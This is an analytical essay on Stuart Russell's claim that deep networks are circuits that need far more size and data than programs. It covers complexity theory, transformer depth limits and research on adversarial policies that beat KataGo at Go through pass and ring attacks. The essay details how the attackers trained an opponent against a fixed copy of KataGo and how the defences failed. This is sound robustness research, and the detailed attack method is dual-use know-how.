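# Stuart Russell's argument that deep learning builds circuits where general AI needs programs

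## What Russell claims, and where he says it

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard AI textbook. Much of his recent work is about how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves.

He has also argued, in various forms since at least 2006, that neural networks are a poor way to represent knowledge. He regards a trained deep network as a circuit, and says it takes an enormous circuit to represent general knowledge that a program can express in a few lines. He concludes that networks need huge amounts of data, learn general concepts only in part, and will not reach general-purpose AI just by getting bigger. General-purpose AI, which others call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is his term for systems that can quickly learn to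 perform well at any task humans can do.

### Circuits and programs

A deep neural network turns one list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the stones on a Go board, into another by multiplying and adding in successive layers. Training adjusts the multipliers, called parameters, until the outputs fit the examples. After that, the wiring and parameters stay fixed, and the input passes through each layer once. A single pass is therefore a circuit, meaning a fixed arrangement of simple operations with no loops. A program is a finite list of instructions that may loop, call itself and use variables, so the same program can handle inputs of any size.

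Russell illustrates the difference in *Unifying Logic and Probability*, a 2014 preprint, with an example that concerns probability models rather than neural networks. Each house in a district has an alarm that either a burglary or an earthquake can set off. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities, needs one earthquake variable for each geological region, and one burglary variable and one alarm variable for each house. Two regions with five houses between them take twelve variables. A thousand houses take more than two thousand, nearly all of them copies of one another. Researchers soon tired of building such diagrams by hand and wrote short programs to do it. The program for this example takes five lines, however many houses there are, to add an earthquake for each region and a burglary and an alarm for each house in that region.

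### Two logics and a page count

Propositional and first-order logic differ in the same way. Propositional logic builds its sentences from symbols that are true or false and have no inner parts. "A white knight is on f3 at move 12" is one symbol, and the same statement about move 13 is a separate, unrelated symbol. First-order logic has objects, relations and the phrase "for all", so one sentence can cover every case of a rule. Russell illustrates this with On(p, c, x, y, t), which means that piece p of colour c is on square x, y at move t. A rule written with these variables holds for any piece, on any square, at any time. Without variables, six kinds of piece, two colours and 64 squares require 768 symbols for a single move, and whoever writes the rules has to repeat them for each case.

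Russell calls what first-order logic has here expressive power. Logicians often use the phrase for what a language can state at all; he uses it as well for how concisely the language can state it. Slides from a lecture he gave in 2006, which class neural networks with the propositional models, measure it in pages:

| Language | How it states the rules of chess | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | General sentences, with variables for pieces, squares and moves | 1 |
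| Propositional logic | A separate statement for each piece, square and move | 100,000 |
| Finite automaton | A list of states of the whole game, with the steps between them | 10^38 |

The 2014 preprint repeats the figures, and so does the version of *Unifying Logic and Probability* published in a computing magazine in 2015. (Online copies of both have lost their superscripts, so the figure for first-order logic, 10^0 pages or one page, appears as "100 pages".) Russell offers the counts as an illustration and doesn't show how he got them. Taken at face value, they put propositional logic much closer to first-order logic than to a bare list of states. The rules get shorter by a factor of 10^33 between the list and propositional logic, and by a further factor of 10^5 between propositional and first-order logic.

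In both versions of the paper, Russell also writes that Bayesian networks are "a propositional formalism, like Boolean circuits" (circuits whose signals are only true or false). He adds that the rules of chess are beyond such formalisms. Given his own figure of 100,000 pages, "beyond" must mean that the rules would be possible to write this way but hopelessly long.

### The rules of Go

The argument later included a second board game, Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a group, and an empty point next to a group is called a liberty. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group is captured and removed from the board. This rule applies to groups of any size or shape.

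In the game of Go, a program can check whether stones are captured by starting from one stone and repeatedly adding neighbouring stones of the same colour until there are none left to add. It then looks for an empty point next to any of them. This takes perhaps a dozen lines of Python and works on a board of any size. A circuit can't keep repeating a step until it finishes, because its number of layers is fixed. Its wiring has to allow in advance for the longest and most twisted chain of stones that might come up.

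### From "things" to Go

Russell returned to the subject in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat* (2020), a podcast conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker. He said the discovery behind deep learning was that people could train "more complicated circuits than we previously would have guessed possible". He thought this was a wonderful advance but only part of a solution. He also guessed that human minds start out with the idea that the world contains things, and remarked that "some circuit languages don't have things as first class entities", whereas first-order logic and programming languages do. A language can refer directly to a first-class entity, so something true of a group of stones, for example, can be stated once about groups.

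In the same conversation, Russell said that a child learns what a giraffe is from one crude drawing in a picture book, while deep learning systems needed thousands, tens of thousands or millions of examples for concepts as simple as that. He thought the universe did not contain enough examples for harder things, such as learning what to do next from everything one has ever perceived.

Russell comes closest to stating this thesis in *If We Succeed* (2022), an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Among his reasons for expecting the field to change course, he lists the "expressive limitations of circuit-based representations" in representing general knowledge, and he explicitly includes deep learning systems in that category. He does not elaborate. The theme also appears in the outline of Bashir's podcast interview, *Stuart Russell: The Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*.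 One heading concerns generalizing well without the full expressive power of first-order logic, and the outline calls deep learning a "weird way to go about it".

The circuit argument and the Go example appeared together in March 2023 in *The Trouble with AI* (Harris, 2023), an episode of Sam Harris's podcast with Russell and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus as guests. A few weeks earlier, the *Financial Times* had reported that a human player could beat Go programs far stronger than any human. Summify's machine-made summary of the episode contrasts Python, as an expressive way to encode knowledge, with inexpressive circuits, and attributes the programs' defeats to weaknesses in how they represent the concepts of the game. The summary is a paraphrase and doesn't say which guest made every point, so it is a guide to the content of the argument but not to Russell's wording.

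Russell uses the Go example more cautiously in writing. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, submitted to a US Senate subcommittee that July, Russell (2023) reports that research in his group had shown how an average player could use an unusual but legal style of play to defeat programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human. He concludes that the superhuman performance of deep learning systems may sometimes be an illusion, because they may fail in situations unlike their training data. The passage does not mention the size of circuits. Systems can generalize badly for many reasons, so the Go result supports a less specific claim here than in the podcast. A year later, in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a talk to safety researchers, Russell (2024) said that scaling up language models "is not the answer" and that many basic concepts were missing, but he did not use Go or circuits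 to support this.

### The argument in four steps

Put together from these texts, the argument runs as follows.

1. A trained deep network is a circuit. Russell states this outright. The testimony describes deep networks as "essentially circuits with billions or trillions of adjustable parameters".
2. A circuit needs great length to state a general rule that a program or first-order logic states briefly. He states this as well, but in pieces: the page counts are about propositional logic, the 2015 article puts Boolean circuits in the same class, and the 2022 essay extends the complaint to deep learning.
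3. The longer the statement of a rule, the more data a learner needs to find it, so networks need huge amounts of data and learn general concepts only in part. This is partly reconstruction. The papers on logic and probability call first-order models "concise—and hence learnable", which is the same thought from the other side.
4. Scaling alone will therefore not yield general-purpose AI. He states the conclusion in nearly these words. The "therefore" is reconstruction.

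The argument depends mainly on the step from the length of the rules to the amount of data needed to learn them, because a large network has ample room to store them. At 3,000 characters a page, 100,000 pages of chess rules come to 300 million characters, while Russell puts the ChatGPT of 2023 at 175 billion parameters. The harder question is whether training would find the rules. The usual reasoning is that a language in which a rule takes n binary digits offers up to 2^n candidates of that length, and the learner needs enough examples to tell the right one from the others. This reasoning treats all the candidates alike. A training method that favours the right sort of candidate can learn from far fewer examples, and the page counts don't show which sort neural network training favours.

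Russell also has a second explanation for why deep learning needs so much data. Discussing the giraffe example in 2020, he told the Future of Life Institute that the most crucial defect was probably the lack of prior knowledge, or of any way to use it in learning. A child already knows what sort of thing an animal is, and that its owner's name has no bearing on its species. He did not blame the length of circuits in that discussion, and his 2022 essay lists prior knowledge and the limits of circuits as separate reasons. The two may be connected, since knowledge is easier to reuse when it is stated in short, general terms, but a network could in principle have one problem without the other. Someone could therefore accept that networks learn inefficiently and still reject the circuit argument.

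Russell also gives reasons for his conclusion about scaling that do not concern the length of circuits. In the testimony he points to LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves, and says that nobody has any idea how language models could do something similar. He also names three breakthroughs still to come: a consistent internal model of the world, a cumulative approach to learning and discovery, and a way to plan over long periods. He makes one more argument from circuits in the testimony, that a language model cannot deliberate for long because its input goes through a fixed number of layers. That argument concerns the time available for thinking, not the size of the circuit needed to represent a rule.

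The claim about circuits applies to the network, not to everything engineers build around it. Russell describes AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, as a traditional game-playing system. It uses tree search to look ahead through possible moves and replies, while deep networks choose which branches to explore and evaluate the positions. The search is an ordinary program with loops, and only the networks are circuits.

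### What he does not claim

Russell thinks general-purpose AI is possible and not necessarily distant. In his 2022 essay, he sees "no fundamental obstacles" to the advances it needs, and asks what evidence there could be that no physical arrangement of atoms can outperform the human brain. In the testimony, he warns against complacency with the example of Ernest Rutherford, who in a speech in September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as moonshine. Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning, went for a walk and conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

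Russell credits deep learning with large advances in object recognition, speech recognition, translation and protein folding, and he expects it to play a "crucial role" in connecting other kinds of system to raw perceptual data. He does not ask for a return to rules that experts write by hand. He points out that science is a body of modular, well-defined knowledge that people learned from data.

### Probabilistic programs and the test-ban monitor

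Russell's preferred alternative is the probabilistic program. Some of its steps draw values at random, so the program describes a range of possible worlds and how probable each one is. A general inference algorithm then works back from observations to the worlds that probably produced them. According to Russell, probabilistic programming languages can efficiently represent any probability model that any other formalism can, and in principle nobody has to derive a new algorithm for each new subject.

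His standard example is NET-VISA, which monitors compliance with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Russell shows the model in *The Future of AI*, a set of slides for a 2021 course at Berkeley. The evidence is waveforms from 150 seismic stations, the question is what happened, and the model describes the geophysics of how events occur, how their signals travel and how stations detect them amid noise.

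The seismic model takes fourteen statements. The first assigns a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counting independent random events, to the number of seismic events in a period. Others assign each event a time, a magnitude and a 0.999 probability of being a natural earthquake. An earthquake's location is drawn from a distribution of where earthquakes tend to happen, and its depth can be up to 700 kilometres. Any other event can occur anywhere on Earth, at depth zero. Further statements give the probability that a station detects an event, based on the event's magnitude, depth and distance from the station. They also give the signal's expected arrival time, with an allowance for error. The model also includes false detections, which no event caused.

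Every statement about an event applies to all events, and the program does not specify how many there were. Inference has to work out the number from the waveforms, along with where and when each event took place. This is the practical value of a language that can refer to objects, since a Bayesian network written by hand would need a full list of events before any data arrived.

Russell reports that the first version took only a few minutes to write, but that in operation the system may build internal representations with hundreds of thousands of random variables. The proposal therefore still uses large networks of variables, but it generates them from a short program as the data require, and the general knowledge stays in the program. The 2021 slides describe NET-VISA as the treaty's operational system.

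The geophysical model is weaker support for the claim about learning, because people wrote it from what they already knew and no algorithm discovered its structure. Russell's comparison with science shows that a civilization can get such knowledge from data over centuries, but it leaves open how a machine should do the same in a reasonable time. Russell also has a reason for building AI this way that would hold even if circuits could learn general rules well. In the 2024 talk, he recommended assembling AI from parts that people understand, with probabilistic programming as one means, so that engineers could analyse the whole system as they analyse an aeroplane or a nuclear power plant.

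The 2021 slides also quote François Chollet, a deep learning researcher, who in 2017 saw promise in "models closer to general-purpose computer programs". A year after the slides, Russell thought it likely that "in the coming decade" the field would move away from end-to-end deep learning, in which one network learns the whole path from raw input to final output. It would return to modular systems built on logic and probability, with deep learning handling perception. He cited Waymo's self-driving cars as an existing example. He gave six reasons, the fourth of which was the limits of circuits. The others were deep learning's performance problems, the chance that these would contribute to the failure of flagship projects such as self-driving cars, the rigour and transparency of systems that reason with explicit knowledge, the need for prior knowledge when learning from few examples, and the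 advantage of being able to improve a system by telling it something instead of retraining it. He acknowledged that his view was "far from universally shared".

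## How much larger a circuit is than a program

The capture rule in Go is simple enough to write as a program and as a circuit, and then to compare the two. The program keeps a set of the stones found so far and a list of points still to visit:

```
captured(stone):
    group = {stone}
    to_visit = [stone]
    while to_visit is not empty:
        point = remove one from to_visit
        for each neighbour of point:
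            if neighbour is empty:
                return false
            if neighbour matches stone and is not in group:
                add neighbour to group and to_visit
    return true
```

The loop stops if it finds a liberty. The text has fewer than 400 characters and doesn't mention the size of the board. On a 19 by 19 board, which has 361 points, the loop never checks more than 1,368 neighbours.

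### Two circuits for one board

A circuit needs separate wiring for each of the 361 points. Suppose each point has a mark that means "belongs to the group", and at first only the starting stone's mark is on. In each round, a point's mark turns on if the point holds a stone of the right colour and its own mark or that of one of its four neighbours was already on. Four OR gates combine the five marks and one AND gate checks for the stone, so each round needs five gates per point, or 1,805 in total. After the last round, about 1,800 more gates check whether any marked stone is next to an empty point.

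Marks move one step per round, so the number of rounds depends on how far the group stretches. A snake-shaped group can fill every other row of the board, with a single stone joining each row to the next at alternate ends. It has 199 stones and its ends are 198 steps apart, so the circuit needs 198 rounds and about 360,000 gates. Groups that zigzag along the diagonals can be somewhat longer, but no two stones in a group can be more than 252 steps apart. This is because each stone on a shortest route touches only the stones before and after it, so its other sides must face points off the route or the edge of the board. The board has enough of these points and edges for a route of at most 253 stones. About 455,000 gates are therefore enough for every possible group.

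A second design takes fewer rounds but many more gates. For every pair of points, it records whether a chain of stones links them within a certain number of steps. If stones link A to B within four steps and B to C within four, they link A to C within eight. The reach doubles each round, so eight rounds cover 256 steps. But each round checks every midpoint for every pair, which takes 361^3, or about 47 million, AND gates and nearly as many OR gates. The eight rounds need roughly 750 million gates in total.

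Each round of this design amounts to multiplying a 361 by 361 table by itself, and faster methods exist for large tables. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, lists an OpenAI proof that the work for an n by n table need only grow at about n^2.25, rather than n^3. This growth rate doesn't show how much work a faster method would save on a table as small as this one.

Both circuits are for a 19 by 19 board. They can handle a smaller board if the unused points hold enemy stones, but a larger board needs a new circuit. Listing the smaller circuit gate by gate takes about 39 bits per gate, one for the type and 19 for each of its two inputs. At 3,000 characters a page, that is about 740 pages, while the program takes an eighth of a page. The circuit is therefore over 5,000 times longer, well short of the factor of 100,000 in Russell's chess figures.

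### The cost for programs in general

The simplest general method for turning a program into a circuit makes a copy of the whole memory for every step, with gates that compute each cell from nearby cells in the previous copy. If the program runs for T steps on a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes on tapes, the circuit needs about T^2 gates. In 1979 Nicholas Pippenger and Michael Fischer reduced this to the order of T log T. They first rearranged the program so that it visits its memory in an order that doesn't depend on the input, so each step needs gates only for the cells it visits. A program that jumps around in memory may take up to about the square of its usual number of steps on a Turing machine.

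If a program can apply a rule quickly, a circuit of manageable size can apply it to inputs of any one fixed size. The circuit becomes unmanageably large only if the program is slow or something limits the circuit's depth.

Proving that a rule needs a large circuit is much harder. The best result for an everyday problem is only weeks old and concerns element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all the items in a list are different. Earlier lower bounds for problems of this kind grew only in proportion to the input length, n, according to Faisal's *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (2026). The new bound, which two outside mathematicians noticed in OpenAI's paper on matrix multiplication, grows as n times a positive but unknown power of log n. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) gives a computer-checked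 version for ordinary Boolean circuits. The audit also constructs a circuit for the problem with at most 4n^2 gates.

P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The answer would be no if any such problem needed circuits that grew faster than any polynomial, but nobody has proved that one does. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) calls P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics. No theorem therefore supports the general claim that everyday knowledge needs enormous circuits, and for rules with fast programs, the conversion above limits how large the circuits need to be.

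A circuit does lose the single text that covers every size. Complexity theorists therefore use a family of circuits, one for each input size. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, explain that a family whose members need not be related can solve problems that no program can, because its description is infinitely long. Theorists usually avoid this by requiring a "uniform" family, in which one program with very little memory can print the circuit for any given size. That program is a finite text covering all sizes, much like the five-line loop that builds burglar-alarm networks.

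In *Unifying Logic and Probability*, Russell remarks that researchers did not treat the code that builds a network as something a learning algorithm could produce. In deep learning, too, engineers usually write the code that lays out the network, and training sets the numbers inside it.

### Weight sharing

That code can supply much of the missing generality. A convolutional network, often used for images and Go boards, applies the same small set of weights at every position. This suits the five-gate rule for spreading marks, because training has to find the rule once per layer instead of once for each of the 361 points, and the same weights can run on a larger board. However, the layers usually have separate weights, so training has to find the rule again for each round. If each layer uses only adjacent points, a mark also moves only one point per layer along a straight row. A network with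 40 such layers can't carry a mark from one end of the snake to the other unless another component sends information across the board. Engineers can remove both limits by using the same weights in every layer and letting the number of layers vary, which amounts to running one layer in a loop.

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, share weights in a similar way. Their input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer applies the same weights at every position. A mechanism called attention also lets each position collect information from any other position within a single layer.

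Transformers are a poor fit for Russell's propositional class. In *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal translate a transformer into a sentence of first-order logic with an added "for most" quantifier. The translation works for transformers whose internal numbers have on the order of log n bits when the input has n tokens. The sentence's variables stand for positions in the input, so one sentence covers inputs of every length. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) notes that first-order logic without "for most" is enough for a restricted, "hard" kind of attention, but not for the soft attention of ordinary transformers.

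Russell could reply that positions are not things, since a group of stones covers many positions and the logic has no variable that stands for a group. But plain first-order logic has trouble with groups too, because no single formula about stones and adjacent points can define "connected" on boards of every size. The definition needs something extra that acts as a loop, such as a counter for the steps taken.

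### How much depth connectivity needs

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2022 that a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC0 if it has a fixed number of layers and the number of bits in its numbers grows logarithmically with the length of the input. TC0 contains the problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length, where each gate tests whether at least k of its inputs are on. A transformer layer processes all positions in parallel, and a circuit of this kind can reproduce one layer in a fixed number of steps, so a fixed number of layers gives a circuit of fixed depth.

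Fixed-depth transformers seem unable to solve connectivity, the problem of finding whether a path joins two points in a graph (a set of points with links between them). If the links work in both directions, this problem is "complete" for a class called L, meaning that any problem in L can be restated as a question about paths in such a graph. L contains every problem a program can solve with memory that grows only as the logarithm of the input size. A fixed-depth transformer that solved connectivity for graphs of every size would therefore put all of L inside TC0. Most complexity theorists think L is larger than TC0, but this is unproved. In March 2026, *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* described a related question, about tracing prerequisites through a deep tree of concepts, as still open for TC0 circuits in general.

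The result doesn't rule out a fixed-depth network that gets every position right on a Go board, which has 361 points. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their limits apply only once inputs are large enough, and that transformers may easily solve the same problems on small ones. Connectivity on a flat grid may also be easier than in graphs generally, and proving that fixed-depth networks can't solve it takes a stronger assumption, that TC0 is smaller than NC1, a class inside L.

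A little extra depth is enough even for general graphs. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, describe a transformer with 17 opening layers, a block of two layers that repeats, and one final layer. The repeated block follows the doubling design from the second Go circuit. One of its layers tries every midpoint, and the other records which pairs are now connected. The block has the same weights each time, so one set of parameters works for graphs of any size, provided the number of repetitions grows as the logarithm of the number of points. A graph of 361 points takes nine repetitions, or 36 layers in all. A graph of 128 points takes 32 layers, and one of 2.1 billion points takes 80.

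The construction also needs n^3 blank tokens as working space, which is 47 million for a Go board, so it isn't a practical way to build a Go program. But it shows that depth is the key resource for this problem. A fixed-depth transformer stays inside TC0 however wide it is made, as long as the width grows only polynomially.

### Why a longer rule might need more examples

A standard calculation puts numbers on the link between the length of a rule and the data needed to learn it. Suppose a learner considers every rule it can write in n bits and picks one that agrees with all its examples. A rule that is wrong in a fraction ε of cases has a chance of at most (1 − ε)^m of agreeing with m random examples, and this is less than e^(−εm). There are up to 2^n rules, so the chance that any rule this bad survives is below 2^n × e^(−εm). To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to have

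m = (n ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. The number grows in proportion to the length of the rule. The table applies the formula to the capture rule, with an error rate of 1% and a 1% chance of failure. The third row assumes ten bits for each of the five gates in a layer, and 252 layers.

| How the rule is written | Length in bits | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 3,200 | 220,000 |
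| Circuit, every gate listed | 18 million | 1.2 billion |
| Circuit, one shared rule per layer | 13,000 | 870,000 |

The first two rows support Russell, since the listed circuit is more than 5,000 times as large as the program. In the third row, a circuit that computes the same function but shares weights across the board is within about a factor of four of the program's size, so much of the gap depends on how the circuit is written. Part of the reduction comes from the engineers' knowledge that the rules of Go are the same everywhere on the board.

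These figures ignore that a learner may favour some rules over others of the same length. If it does, the relevant length is the number of bits needed to identify the right rule in the learner's order of preference. A training method that favours repetitive circuits could therefore find the capture rule quickly, even if the full list of gates ran to 740 pages.

The number of parameters in a network doesn't by itself determine how much data it needs. Networks with many more parameters than training examples often do well on new cases, but the same networks can memorize random labels when trained on them. What a network learns depends on the data and the training method as well as on its size. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that the limits of parallel computation might help learning by narrowing the range of possible rules, though they had no evidence for this.

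A concise language does not guarantee good learning either. Markov logic networks attach numerical weights to sentences of first-order logic, and Russell reports in the 2015 version of *Unifying Logic and Probability* that weights trained on one number of objects do not carry over to a different number. He also says there that little is known about how to make learning new dependencies and predicates computationally feasible. A few examples may be enough to identify a short program, but finding it still requires searching an enormous number of programs. Neural network training avoids that search by adjusting numbers gradually, which is a large part of its appeal.

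Another gap in the calculation is that it measures errors on cases drawn from the same source as the examples, so a low error rate doesn't rule out failure on rare cases. If long, winding groups turn up in one game in 10,000, a rule that fails on all of them can still have an error rate far below 1%.

### When training finds the general rule

Experiments on smaller problems show that training can find a general method, at least up to the length that the network's depth allows. In their 2025 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers to track five objects through a series of rearrangements. They used 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 steps and measured how many steps each network could track before its accuracy fell below 95%. Doubling that number took about 4.8 more layers, close to their theoretical prediction. According to their fitted lines, a 6-layer network reaches about 23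 steps and a 24-layer network about 310. Doubling the width adds only about seven steps.

This is good evidence that trained networks can use depth in the way the theory describes. It isn't evidence that they learn efficiently, since they had 100 million sequences from which to learn a rule for combining rearrangements that fits in a 60 by 60 table. The tests used no sequences longer than those in training, so they don't show how the networks would perform on longer ones.

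*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) analyses a simplified transformer with L layers, which can correctly trace connections in graphs whose points are up to 3^L steps apart. Five layers can therefore reach 243 steps, more than the length of the Go snake. But training can lead the transformer to learn a shortcut instead of this general rule, so that it guesses whether two points are connected from how many links they have.

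Whether the network learns the step-by-step method or the shortcut depends on the training graphs. If the network can trace most of them, the step-by-step method keeps giving right answers, while the shortcut reports false connections in graphs made of separate pieces, so training removes the shortcut. If many of the graphs are connected but too long for the network to trace, the step-by-step method fails on them and the shortcut gets them right, so training strengthens the shortcut. Giving more weight to graphs the network can trace suppressed the shortcut, and the same change helped standard transformers generalize.

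Russell is therefore right that a network may learn only part of a general concept, even one as simple as being connected. But the length of the circuit doesn't explain the failure in this case, because the network was large enough to carry out the correct method and learned it when trained on suitable examples. Adding more unsuitable examples made it more likely to learn the shortcut instead.

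## What the attack on Go programs shows

The defeats that Russell cites began with *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), by Wang, Gleave and colleagues. Russell is one of its eleven authors and contributed guidance and feedback. The team attacked KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu that was then the strongest publicly available Go program.

Like AlphaGo, KataGo combines a neural network with a tree search. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains that the search chooses better moves than the network would alone. KataGo plays against itself, and training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose. The program's strength depends largely on how many positions the search examines per move, counted in "visits". Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits.

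### Training an opponent for one program

The team built an adversarial policy, a program that learns to beat one particular opponent and may be weak against everyone else. They could run KataGo's network on any position and see its outputs, but not its parameters. During games, their program could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The adversary started as a random network and played against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from the games. Training used only the adversary's moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would lose every game to the strongest KataGo, so the team began with an early version that played without search. Each time the adversary won often enough, the team made KataGo stronger, first by using later versions and then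 by increasing its search, up to 131,072 visits.

Training the main adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one graphics processor, which the team estimated was 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues later revised that share to 10% in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

### The pass attack

The team's first success took much less computation. After about 20 processor-days, an adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by exploiting how games are scored. Under the computer rules that KataGo used, a game ends when both players pass, and every stone on the board counts as alive. Human players would normally agree that stray stones inside enemy territory are dead and remove them before scoring. This adversary secured one corner and left stray stones across the rest of the board. KataGo passed, the adversary passed,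 and KataGo got no points for the areas with stray stones in them.

KataGo had trained under these computer rules, and Wang and colleagues had turned off the options that make it follow human custom, so its early passing was a real misjudgement and not, as some people suspected, just a matter of custom. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247, with its estimated chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move. Once a hand-written rule stopped KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. The error was about when to stop playing, so it has little bearing on whether a network can represent groups and liberties.

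### The cyclic attack

With the passing rule in place, the team repeated the training and got a very different strategy. KataGo builds a ring of connected stones around a small enemy group, and the adversary surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. Wang and colleagues describe one such game, in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move:

- **Moves 1 to 10.** White opens badly. KataGo puts its own chance of winning above 90%, and a strong human would also have a large advantage from this position.
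- **Move 20.** White starts a small square group that looks dead by normal standards. Elsewhere, it plays mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, which leaves the centre to Black.
- **Move 74.** White begins to use the "dead" stones in an encirclement. Over more than a hundred moves, it surrounds a black group in the top left that loops around and connects to itself.
- **Move 189.** Until this point, Black could have saved the ring with a simple move that someone with a few months' experience might find. It plays elsewhere, White closes the gap, and the ring is lost. The game goes on for another 109 moves, but Black has no chance of recovering.

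In games like this, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits to find the right move in each of five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, and it chose a losing move every time.

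The adversary is a poor Go player. It ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level, over more than 2,300 public games on an online server. A member of the team who was new to Go beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points.

Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but one of the team wrote in a comment on the LessWrong forum post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's best human would rank among the top 250 professionals. But the adversary lost to the commenter, a self-described weak amateur.

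People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an enormous advantage. In his Senate testimony, Russell credited the feat to an average player, which understates Pelrine's skill, but the plan is clear enough that other people have used it against several leading programs.

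### Miscounting around a ring

Wu proposed an explanation in the comments on the same LessWrong post. In a convolutional network like KataGo's, each layer mostly passes information between neighbouring points, so the network could count a group's liberties by passing totals from stone to stone. If a total of three arrives from the east at a stone that touches one more liberty, a total of four passes to the west. This works for a group that branches like a tree. But in a ring, the total can return to where it started and the network can count the same liberties again, so a ring with three liberties might seem to have six, then nine.

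Wu compares this to a common programming mistake. The capture program in the previous section keeps a record of the stones it has already found. A program that instead only avoids stepping straight back to the previous stone works on a branching group but goes around a ring forever. A network does stop, because it has a fixed number of layers, but its count is too high.

Large rings that are in danger probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of normal games, according to Wu, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn the more complicated method. Small rings are common, and the network needs only a few layers to recognize them. Wu was more than 70% confident that this combination of convolution and scarce data was the main reason for the failure.

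There is good evidence that the ring itself matters. Wu found that KataGo's error went away when he edited a position to break the ring, even if the inner group stayed surrounded. Wang and colleagues then compared the network's internal values on pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones. The ring was complete in one position and broken in the other, but the best move and the safety of every group were the same. The values were similar until layer 26, where a few of the 256 channels (separate maps of the board) differed sharply. These channels showed nothing unusual when the ring was broken in both positions, and extra training on ring positions changed the same channels.

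These tests show that the network reacts to rings, but they don't show that it counts their liberties more than once. A commenter on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of Leela Zero's network, suggested a more specific test using eyes, the empty spaces that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes is safe from capture, so a network that counted one eye twice should rate a doomed ring as almost certainly safe. No one seems to have published results from such a test.

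Wu is more tentative in the Go Magic interview, where he says people are not entirely sure of the cause. He describes a different faulty shortcut, a rule of thumb for judging whether an eye is real, which fails on rings. That shortcut would make some living rings look dead. The attack depends on the opposite mistake, so KataGo's trouble with rings may have more than one cause.

### Attempts to fix it

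In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from ring positions he chose by hand, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a new KataGo network that was using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same network using 4,096 visits.

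Tseng and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first attack, tested three defences. One was Wu's added training, which had by then run for longer. For another, they put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat it and it then learned to beat the adversary. They also built a new Go program around a transformer instead of a convolutional network. They trained new adversaries against each defence:

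| Defence | New attack | Visits by the defender | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added training, to December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Added training, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added training, to May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, continuing the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
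| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacks on the first two defences took 5% to 26% of the computing that went into the defender. The defences did make attacks harder. For example, the separately trained ring attack won only 4% of games when the defender had 4,096 visits.

Each round of training taught KataGo to handle the latest ring but not the next one. The new rings differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside. Tseng and colleagues say these differences are subtle to humans and hardly affect how hard the attack is to stop. To stop it, a person only has to capture the weak group inside the ring in time.

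In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture, because the superko rule forbids any move that repeats an earlier position of the whole board. The network makes this mistake even though ordinary code has already applied the rule and included a list of the forbidden moves in its input.

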